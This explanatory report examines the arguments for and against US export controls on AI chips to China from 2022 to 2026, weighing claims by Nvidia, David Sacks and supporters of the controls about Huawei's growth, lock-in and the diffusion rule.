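# Arguments against US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2025, and the replies to them

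## What did the controls restrict, and who objected?

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Export controls forbid sending a product to a given country or buyer without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Two administrations have rewritten the rules for China several times. An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The US company Nvidia designs the best known, including the H100, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a rival series called Ascend. The objectors to the controls differ widely in their views. They include Nvidia and its chief executive Jensen Huang, David Sacks, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and critics of an AI arms race.

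### Why Washington chose chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and using one is nearly all a matter of multiplying those numbers together. An ordinary processor does a few things at a time, very fast, while an AI chip does thousands of simple multiplications at once. Training a model means running data through it and adjusting the numbers after each pass to improve the output. Developers spread that job over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less calculation per answer, but the calculation has to be repeated for every question. The supply of chips therefore limits how many people can use a model, as well as how large a model a developer can train. Inference is often limited by how quickly high-bandwidth memory, stacked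 beside the chip, can supply it with data. "Compute" usually means the total calculating capacity available, roughly the number of chips times the performance of each.

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can restrict few things other than chips. Researchers publish their methods, and anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it. Chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make them, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips, but the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, under what BIS calls the Foreign Direct Product Rule. BIS extended that claim to advanced AI chips in 2022. Officials can also measure a chip's performance, which lets them avoid some hard questions, such as how to define artificial intelligence. When companies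 asked BIS for its definition, Assistant Secretary Kendler (2022) replied in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

The October 2022 controls, set out in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered finished chips and supercomputers as well as the means of making chips. They required a licence to send American tools to any Chinese factory capable of producing logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (a smaller number means a more advanced process), and set similar limits for memory chips. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. Separate US controls have applied since 2020 to any factory in the world that uses US technology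 to make chips for Huawei. In 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

The 2022 rule already touched chips, the tools for making them, and the components of those tools, although *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as blocking the three in turn. The distinction between chips and equipment matters because the dispute is mostly about chips. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Smith (2026) finds very little disagreement over chipmaking equipment. Smith adds that the chip controls are only worth arguing about because the equipment controls have worked so well. If Chinese factories could make all the good AI chips they wanted, refusing to sell China American ones would achieve little.

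### The China rules from 2022 to January 2026

The first rule restricted a chip only if it could both perform more than 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to most Chinese buyers, meaning that it would refuse a licence unless the applicant could show good reason to grant one.

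The original rule covered only chips that combined high calculating power with a fast link, so Nvidia left the calculating power largely alone and slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a second. It sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap a year after the original rule, with a package it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new thresholds were based on total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, and on performance density, which relates that figure to the area of the chip. Officials said the density threshold would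 capture the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

In November 2023, Nvidia announced a redesigned chip, the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast high-bandwidth memory. This made it poor for training but rather good for inference, and the export rules at the time mainly targeted raw computing power.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would also need an export licence. The administration said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025). In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's US rival AMD on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Beijing then reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying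 the H20, according to Energy Daily.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, with 25% going to the US government. The statute behind the controls forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the administration's solution is to collect the money as an import tariff. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes how the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, incur the 25% tariff on arrival, and then go on to China. The Service considers it debatable whether this complies with either prohibition. It also doubts that anyone with standing to sue would want to, since a company that won its case might lose its licences.

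The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200. The ceiling is a total processing performance of 21,000, plus a limit on memory bandwidth. On the same measure, the 2022 threshold of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits is 4,800, so officials may now approve chips with more than four times the processing performance that first triggered the controls.

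The conditions are fairly demanding, though. An exporter may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of those in China and several other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change by arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in the words of a BIS press release. Very few H200s had reached China by mid-2026, partly because of restrictions on the Chinese side.

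### The case for the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that with fewer good chips, Chinese developers can train fewer and smaller models and run them for fewer users, and the Chinese armed forces get less use from them. Kendler listed the military uses that worried BIS in 2022, including faster planning and logistics, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and also cited surveillance that violates human rights. Supporters think a buyer's promise of civilian use is not enough, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research. Kendler also said that the United States had once aimed only to stay some way ahead in such technologies, but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible". By 2026 supporters had a more concrete example in Anthropic's Mythos model, whose reported hacking ability they saw as the kind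 of advantage worth keeping. Smith calls this reasoning coherent but notes that it rests on many assumptions. The assumption most open to challenge is that China cannot make up the missing compute itself.

### Three objections that do not add up to one

Huang disputes that assumption. In remarks prepared for two House committees in December 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he argued that keeping American suppliers out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. He proposes selling China chips good enough to win customers from Huawei, which in 2025 already meant chips better than the H20. He does not argue for unlimited sales, and in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he told the Senate Banking Committee, two days after the House remarks, that the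 United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

On 15 July 2025, as news broke that H20 sales would resume, Sacks told CNBC that America's best and latest chips should not go to China. Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reports that Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and thought it important to take market share from Huawei. So Sacks accepted Huang's argument only for an old, weakened chip, and agreed with supporters of the controls about the leading ones. He objected mainly to tight limits on other countries, such as the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 on chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration rescinded that May. He argued that such limits would push those countries towards Chinese technology.

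Sacks no longer holds the White House post from which he made these arguments. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he reached the 130-day limit for special government employees in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios.

Huang told the senators that "America must win the global AI competition", and Sacks and most supporters of the controls would agree. The disagreement among them is over which sales policy would win it. Critics who fear an arms race think the competition itself is the danger. They argue that if China is cut off, it will build faster, trust less, and have little reason to cooperate on AI safety. This objection applies to the equipment controls at least as much as to the chip controls, so it goes well beyond what Nvidia is asking for. It also does not naturally lead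 to Huang's remedy, because someone who fears that two countries are developing AI too fast in response to each other has no obvious reason to want more chips sold to both.

Evidence for one objection can therefore count against another. If Huang is right that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, Washington would have leverage over China's AI industry. Anyone who wants to beat China would welcome that, but Beijing would see it as a threat. And if Sacks was right to hold back the leading chips, then denial works at least for the most advanced chips, which is most of what supporters of the controls claim.

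### Who stands to gain

Nvidia has a great deal of money at stake. H20 sales came to $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, about a tenth of the company's revenue. In the same quarter Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that the new licence requirement had left without buyers (NVIDIA, 2025). In the following quarter, sales to customers with a Chinese billing address fell to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Huang has put the whole Chinese AI market at $50 billion. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the hearing of 3 December 2026, at which the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having spent years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that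 if advanced chips were going to China the door "must be slammed shut". Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile source from a watchdog group, points to the extensive AI investments of Sacks, a venture capitalist.

The supporters have interests too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is among the most outspoken. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so a rule that leaves them short of compute helps Anthropic, whether or not it helps national security. American AI companies also buy from the same limited supply of chips, so a large Chinese order could delay theirs. BIS evidently took that possibility seriously, since it made protecting American orders a condition of every H200 licence.

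## Did the controls strengthen Huawei and China's AI industry?

Nvidia argues that the controls gave Huawei willing customers, which subsidies alone could not easily have done. A newcomer's first chips are usually worse than the market leader's, and their software has faults that only show up in heavy use. Chinese internet companies had little reason to put up with this while they could buy from Nvidia, but many turned to Huawei once the controls cut them off. Their orders help pay for Huawei's next design, and their engineers find the faults in its software. Nvidia loses the same sales, so it has less to spend on its own research.

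In August 2022, shortly before the October rule, the Commerce Department told Nvidia to stop selling A100s to Chinese customers, which put about $400 million of sales at risk. Nvidia first warned that the loss could slow development of the H100, according to The Wire China (2023). In May 2023 Huang emphasized Chinese competition, telling the Financial Times that if China could not buy chips from the United States, it would build them itself. Two years later, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, he spoke as if this had happened. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as saying that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up, and were "a failure". A week later he told investors that China's $50 billion market was "effectively closed to US industry", according to EconoTimes.

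*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a more limited case. It accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military and supports keeping allied controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment. It objects to closing the whole commercial market because, it argues, American chip companies cannot finance each new generation from domestic sales alone. Its main example is Huawei's Ascend 910, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it had a slightly better version. But earlier restrictions on factories making chips for Huawei forced that move. The ban on selling American AI chips to Chinese companies had barely begun when the new version appeared, so the example does little to show that lost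 Nvidia sales strengthened Huawei.

### What the market-share figures count

Huang says Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% when President Biden took office in January 2021 to 50% in May 2025 and zero by October 2025. He gave the zero figure again in a 2026 interview, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. The research firm Bernstein estimated the share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8% in the coming years. Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, gives 39% for 2024 and the same 8% forecast.

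Some of the disagreement may come from uncertainty about Huawei's chip numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, against 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. The chip analysts SemiAnalysis give a much higher estimate for Huawei of 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, according to The Decoder. Counting only these two companies, Nvidia's share of units, rather than revenue, would be 83% with the first Huawei estimate and 66% with the second.

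Huang's figure of zero covers only direct sales. In December 2026 he told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports the controls, cites an independent estimate that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined performance of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Nvidia can therefore supply a large part of China's AI hardware even with no legal market there.

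American rules were the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China until the summer of 2025, when Washington let H20 sales resume and Beijing then blocked them. The National (2025) cites media reports that attribute Beijing's block to an investigation into alleged "backdoor features" in the H20, which Nvidia denies exist. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner adds that Beijing also barred its companies from buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, but did not rule out purchases of the more advanced B30A, which China could not yet replicate.

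Most of the fall to 50% happened under American restrictions, but both governments contributed to the final drop to zero. Washington decided which chips Nvidia could offer, and Beijing rejected the ones it thought Huawei could replace. Washington still withholds the much stronger Blackwell generation, so nobody knows how many of those chips Beijing would have let in.

### China's own plans

Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Feith points out that China came to dominate or supply itself in solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail, although the United States never imposed comparable controls on them. ITIF's own figures support this reply. China set up national chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, well before the AI chip controls. A third fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion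 yuan, was almost 70% larger than the second. The controls may therefore have added some urgency to the policy, but they did not start it.

The controls may still have changed how private companies behaved. A government can pay for factories, but it has more trouble persuading an internet company to rebuild its software around a worse chip. The controls gave such companies a commercial reason to do what Beijing already wanted. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

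Huawei has gained business. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 at $12 billion, at least 60% more than the year before. Most of the orders are for the Ascend 950PR, which entered mass production in March. This growth is the best evidence for Huang's account. For comparison, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in one quarter that autumn.

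### What limits Huawei's output

More orders help Huawei this year only if it can make more chips, and two shortages limit how many it can make. One is factory capacity. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, lacks the most advanced equipment, so it gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does with comparable technology. Tom's Hardware also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips.

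The other limit is high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the tighter one for now. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

Some American officials have thought much more highly of Huawei. Press reports on the H200 decision said the White House was impressed by CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed this in a letter to the Commerce Secretary from its chairman, John Moolenaar. He pointed out that the Huawei system uses more than five times as many chips, and that critical components of the 910C came from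 TSMC and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million pieces of TSMC silicon. Huawei's past sales figures therefore overstate what China could make by itself.

By a rough calculation, the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would have about 4% to 6% of the computing power of those made by American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei produces two million AI chips that year. Feith puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, so Huawei's two million would equal 250,000 to 400,000 leading Nvidia chips. Feith also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that American production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300s.

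The Council puts Huawei's production at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though it assumes that Huawei's production doubles again in 2027. The Institute expects Huawei to produce much less in 2026 than the Council does, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 1% to 2% of American production.

These percentages can be misleading, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei could replace it in China without matching its total output. Nvidia legally sold about a million chips there in 2024, mostly weakened models, and two million Ascends would be twice that number. The Council replies that Chinese demand is growing exponentially. Huawei may well fill most of the legal market and still leave Chinese developers with far less compute than American ones.

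Huang's argument looks stronger over a longer period. Huawei can spend its revenue on new factories and equipment, and The Decoder reports that the company's own plants could soon rival SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow as Chinese production grows through 2030. If Huawei catches up around then, the customers it gained in the mid-2020s will have helped. But it will also have needed machines and memory that the equipment controls are meant to deny it. Most of Huang's opponents want to tighten those controls.

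### Nvidia's research budget

The other half of Nvidia's argument, that losing Chinese sales would hurt its revenue and research, has fared worse. In the quarter to October 2026 Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Huang once valued the whole Chinese market at $50 billion, which Nvidia now takes in about every six weeks. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter with no Chinese sales of data-centre AI chips, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia is not obviously short of research money either. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, and expected operating expenses, which include research, of about $11 billion in the next. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, had already mocked the idea that companies this profitable needed Chinese sales to pay for research.

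Nvidia also has more orders than it can fill. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling the following year, but that Nvidia expected growth of about 70% because supply was short. She expected the shortage to last at least through the company's 2028 financial year. While it lasts, missing out on Chinese orders probably costs Nvidia little, but the company could still lose from the controls later if supply catches up with demand and Huawei has kept the Chinese customers.

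Other American suppliers were less able to replace lost sales. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no evidence that they shifted their business to the United States or friendly countries. The suppliers' shares lost about $130 billion in value, and their bank borrowing, profitability and employment fell. The study covers controls on particular Chinese buyers across many industries, so its results may not carry over to a company with more demand than it can meet. They do show that export controls can cost American businesses money, and that Nvidia's recent profits are a poor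 measure of those costs.

### The H200 as a partial test

Relaxing the controls on the H200 brought back few of Nvidia's sales in China, which suggests that the controls were not the only thing keeping the company out. According to Feith, China had received none of the chips by April 2026. In the quarter to July, Nvidia shipped some to China under US licences, worth less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling the full number of H200s its licences covered, and that the company took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year.

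Someone who agrees with Huang can say that the offer came too late. By 2026 Chinese companies had spent years adapting to Huawei's chips, and Beijing felt able to turn away a chip it would once have welcomed. Supporters of the controls see the refusal as proof that Beijing wants Nvidia out whatever Washington does, so selling chips would give the US little lasting influence. SemiAnalysis similarly expects that China will never want to depend on foreign powers for AI hardware.

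Feith offers less flattering explanations for the refusal. Some in Beijing may want to force Chinese developers to use Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips through smugglers, overseas purchases and rented foreign data centres. If so, the poor sales are weak evidence of whether Huawei's chips are good enough.

Beijing made its choice after three years of the 2022 controls, so the test cannot show what would have happened without them. It is better evidence about Huang's remedy. Licensing a fairly good chip in 2026 did not win back the Chinese market, even if Huang is right about how Nvidia lost it.

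### Scarcity, efficiency and enough compute

Critics also argue that the controls led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently, and their favourite example is DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the company said it had used 2,048 H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.6 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so DeepSeek spent far more than that to develop the model. But the company did reduce its training costs, partly by programming the chips carefully so that they didn't have to wait for one another's data.

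DeepSeek trained its models on thousands of Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China when they came out. Its success is better evidence that the first version of the controls had gaps than that a real chip shortage would do Chinese developers no harm. American companies can also adopt DeepSeek's efficient methods and apply them to a much larger stock of chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also complained of shortages. These complaints may be partly meant for officials in Beijing or Washington, but they count against the view that the controls have no effect. Moolenaar's letter cites a December 2025 report that DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips to train its next models.

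An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models "optimized to perform on domestic hardware" proved that China could build competitive AI systems at scale. However, a developer can train a model on Nvidia chips and then adapt it to run on Huawei's, so these models are better evidence that Chinese hardware can run advanced models than that it can train them.

Chinese models may also owe some of their quality to American ones. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith says that Chinese companies do this at scale and without permission. If so, the narrow gap between Chinese and American models partly reflects copying, and it is weaker evidence that the controls failed or that scarcity made Chinese developers inventive. Unlike home-grown efficiency, distillation also depends on having a stronger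 model to copy. We can't tell from this how much each cause contributes to the narrow gap.

Huang also claims that China has enough compute anyway. In April 2026 he argued with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about this and what it means for cyber risk. In May he said that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

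Whether China has enough AI chips depends on what they are for. It probably has enough to train some very capable models, and one good model may be enough for some dangerous uses. Using such a model to search thousands of programs for security holes at once takes many more chips, as does serving hundreds of millions of people or running the experiments that lead to the next model. Chinese companies still seem to want considerably more chips for those purposes than they have. They would be unlikely to take the legal risks of smuggling and pay middlemen if Huawei could already supply all they needed.

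## Would wider chip sales keep the world on American technology?

China is building its own AI chips, but most countries can't build their own and will have to buy them. Sacks wanted them to buy American chips, and the policy he opposed most was the Biden administration's diffusion rule.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule a week before it left office, and it was due to take effect in May 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would have almost unrestricted access to American AI chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, would stay shut out. All other countries fell into a middle group. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this put India, Israel and Switzerland alongside Yemen.

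Each country in the middle group could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year, needed no licence and didn't count towards the limit. A company from the middle group could import up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 if it met strict security requirements and cut its supply ties to China. American cloud companies with blanket permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

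CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s provide more than twice the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But the limit capped total performance rather than the number of chips, so a country that bought Nvidia's newer GB300s would reach it with about 13,000. A country under the limit would also fall further behind the United States and its closest partners each year, as they kept building without one.

The rule had three aims, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The first was to keep the largest clusters of chips and the most powerful models in the United States and a few allied countries. The second was to promote American products by letting most ordinary commercial orders go ahead. The third was to gain leverage over other governments, which would have to adopt American security standards to get more chips.

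Many governments in the middle group were unhappy with the rule. India and Israel complained, and Poland and the Baltic states had reason to feel slighted after years of supporting American security policy. The rule also did not set out how a country could move into the favoured group. CSIS compared this to telling a child not to bother trying, and expected some of these countries to try to depend less on Washington.

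### Sacks's case for selling widely

Sacks reasoned that governments wanting AI data centres will build them with whatever chips they can buy. Their engineers then learn the chips' tools, and local companies write software for the chips, so the next order tends to go to the same supplier. If Washington limits sales during this first round of building, some buyers will turn to Huawei, and lifting the limits later may not bring them back. On this view, market share is a security goal in itself, and a sale to a friendly country helps the United States even if Washington gets nothing else in return.

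He made this argument at an investment forum in Riyadh in May 2025, at the start of President Trump's tour of the Gulf. He said the diffusion rule had "literally restricted" the spread of American technology around the world, Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters. He added that the rule was originally meant to keep chips from hostile countries and was never meant to apply to friends and allies.

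In June he criticised a 2023 Biden rule that had held up most AI chip shipments to the Gulf. "We're basically going to push them into the arms of China," he said at an Amazon event in Washington. If Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, he said, "that means we lost" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

In July Sacks defended the H20 sales to China on the same grounds, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports. In December, four days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", and signalled doubt that the approach would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). This weakened his argument about China, but it is little evidence about Saudi Arabia or Indonesia, which have no domestic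 chipmaker like Huawei to protect.

### How strong is the lock-in?

The argument depends heavily on lock-in, the difficulty of switching away from a technology once users have built their software and skills around it. For AI chips, this mostly means CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which runs only on Nvidia's chips. Many AI developers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which runs each operation using a small program called a kernel. Engineers have spent years tuning CUDA kernels to the memory and links of Nvidia's chips.

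A developer who moves to another company's chip may need to change little of the code that defines the model, but somebody has to supply new kernels, work out why some are slow, and check that the results still match. CUDA also improves as more people use it, because they report bugs and publish code that others can build on.

In his April 2026 argument with Patel, Huang compared Nvidia's position to x86 and ARM, the chip designs behind most personal computers and phones. Software built for one doesn't run directly on the other, and he said most people don't want to spend the time and energy needed to replace such a platform. But Apple moved its Mac computers from x86 to ARM-based chips starting in 2020, and supplied translation software so that old programs kept working.

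Huang also said that policies like the chip controls had pushed the American telecommunications industry out of most of the world. The usual example is 5G, the mobile network technology that Huawei sold widely while the United States had no large supplier of its own. This is a weak argument against export controls, because they did not cause the decline of Lucent, the biggest American maker of network equipment, which merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, long before 5G. But Huawei won over many countries with good, cheap equipment despite American warnings, and network operators that later had to remove it found that expensive.

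Patel answered that Tesla had sold excellent electric cars in China, and Apple excellent phones, without making China dependent on either. Huang replied that people can change their brand of car from one day to the next, but computing isn't like that. The phone example may support Huang more than Patel. Chinese phone makers did very well against Apple, but they kept using Google's Android software, and Huawei launched its own operating system only after American restrictions cut it off from Google in 2019.

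Patel's other objection was that developers can move AI models between chips, and that the leading developers already do. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Earlier in the conversation, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, Patel said that five giant cloud companies provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and that such companies can write their own kernels. Huang said that moving a model takes a lot of work, and that buyers in the Middle East and the global south would want models that run well "out of the box".

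Both are probably right, but about different customers. A university or a small company has no team of kernel engineers and will stay with whatever works. A Gulf company that spends billions on a data centre can hire such a team, and orders of that size matter most for market share. Strong lock-in would also keep existing Nvidia customers from switching during a few years of restrictions. The risk Sacks described is therefore greatest with countries buying their first large batch of chips.

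Huang's longer-term fear is that Chinese developers will tune their free, downloadable models for Huawei's chips, and that countries which adopt the models will then want the chips. Patel doubted this would last, because Nvidia's engineers could adapt the same models to run well on Nvidia hardware. The disagreement depends on how much performance a model loses in moving from Huawei's chips to Nvidia's, and neither of them offered measurements of that loss.

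### From limits to a sales programme

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before the rule was due to take effect. One reason it gave was that the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. On the day of the announcement, BIS also issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips, Asia Times reported, so the administration was not relying only on the appeal of American products.

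The same week, the administration announced deals that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated could let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import more than a million chips. In October the head of Humain, a Saudi AI company, said it had promised American officials not to buy from Huawei and that he was confident the US would approve its chip purchases, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Sacks could cite this as proof that offering American chips keeps Huawei out. But Humain made the promise because it still needed Washington's permission, and the diffusion rule was meant to use the need for permission in much the same way.

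In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to sell chips, data centres, software, models and applications as a package, which officials call the American AI stack. The Commerce Department invited consortia of companies to apply in March 2026. By July it had received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). Officials also warned that they had too few staff for the work.

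Commerce named the first 33 consortia in November. It had by then renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". According to Stan (2026), *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, the chosen companies get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals that don't cover the whole stack.

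These figures measure how many companies want to sell, but they don't show that any foreign government has signed a contract it would otherwise have given to Huawei. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The best evidence against that worry would be a country that was about to choose Chinese technology but chose American technology instead.

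### Could Huawei have filled the gap?

Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei had very few chips to export. It could not meet demand in China, and CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the middle-group countries in the short term. A government that Washington turned away in 2025 would more likely have waited or bought fewer chips than built a large data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips. But Sacks was talking about a five-year period, and Huawei may have many more chips to sell by 2030.

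Chinese models can spread much sooner than Chinese chips, because anyone can download them. CSIS noted that the diffusion rule might have encouraged this. The rule put export controls on the most powerful models trained on American chips but exempted those whose developers published them, which gave middle-group countries a reason to favour open models. Many of the best open models are Chinese. CSIS also thought that some countries might build a modest AI industry independent of both the United States and China. In either case, the United States could lose influence even if Huawei sold no chips.

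Feith objects to using chip sales as the measure of success. He shares the goal of American technology dominating world markets, but counts cloud services, models and applications as well as chips. If Nvidia sells to a Chinese cloud company, Nvidia's market share rises, but the Chinese company can use the chips to train better models and compete with American cloud companies in other countries. A sale to an American cloud company in Malaysia doesn't have this drawback.

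The Carnegie Endowment proposed an option between the diffusion rule and open sales. It would have kept the rule's country groups but admitted the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the top one, given India a higher limit, and dropped the 7% rule for cloud companies. It would also have cut the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s to 300, because a buyer could collect large numbers of chips through several shell companies. Carnegie agreed with Sacks that angering allies does harm, and warned that if Washington restricted chip sales to everyone, Japan and the Netherlands might stop helping to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

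### Diversion and rented chips

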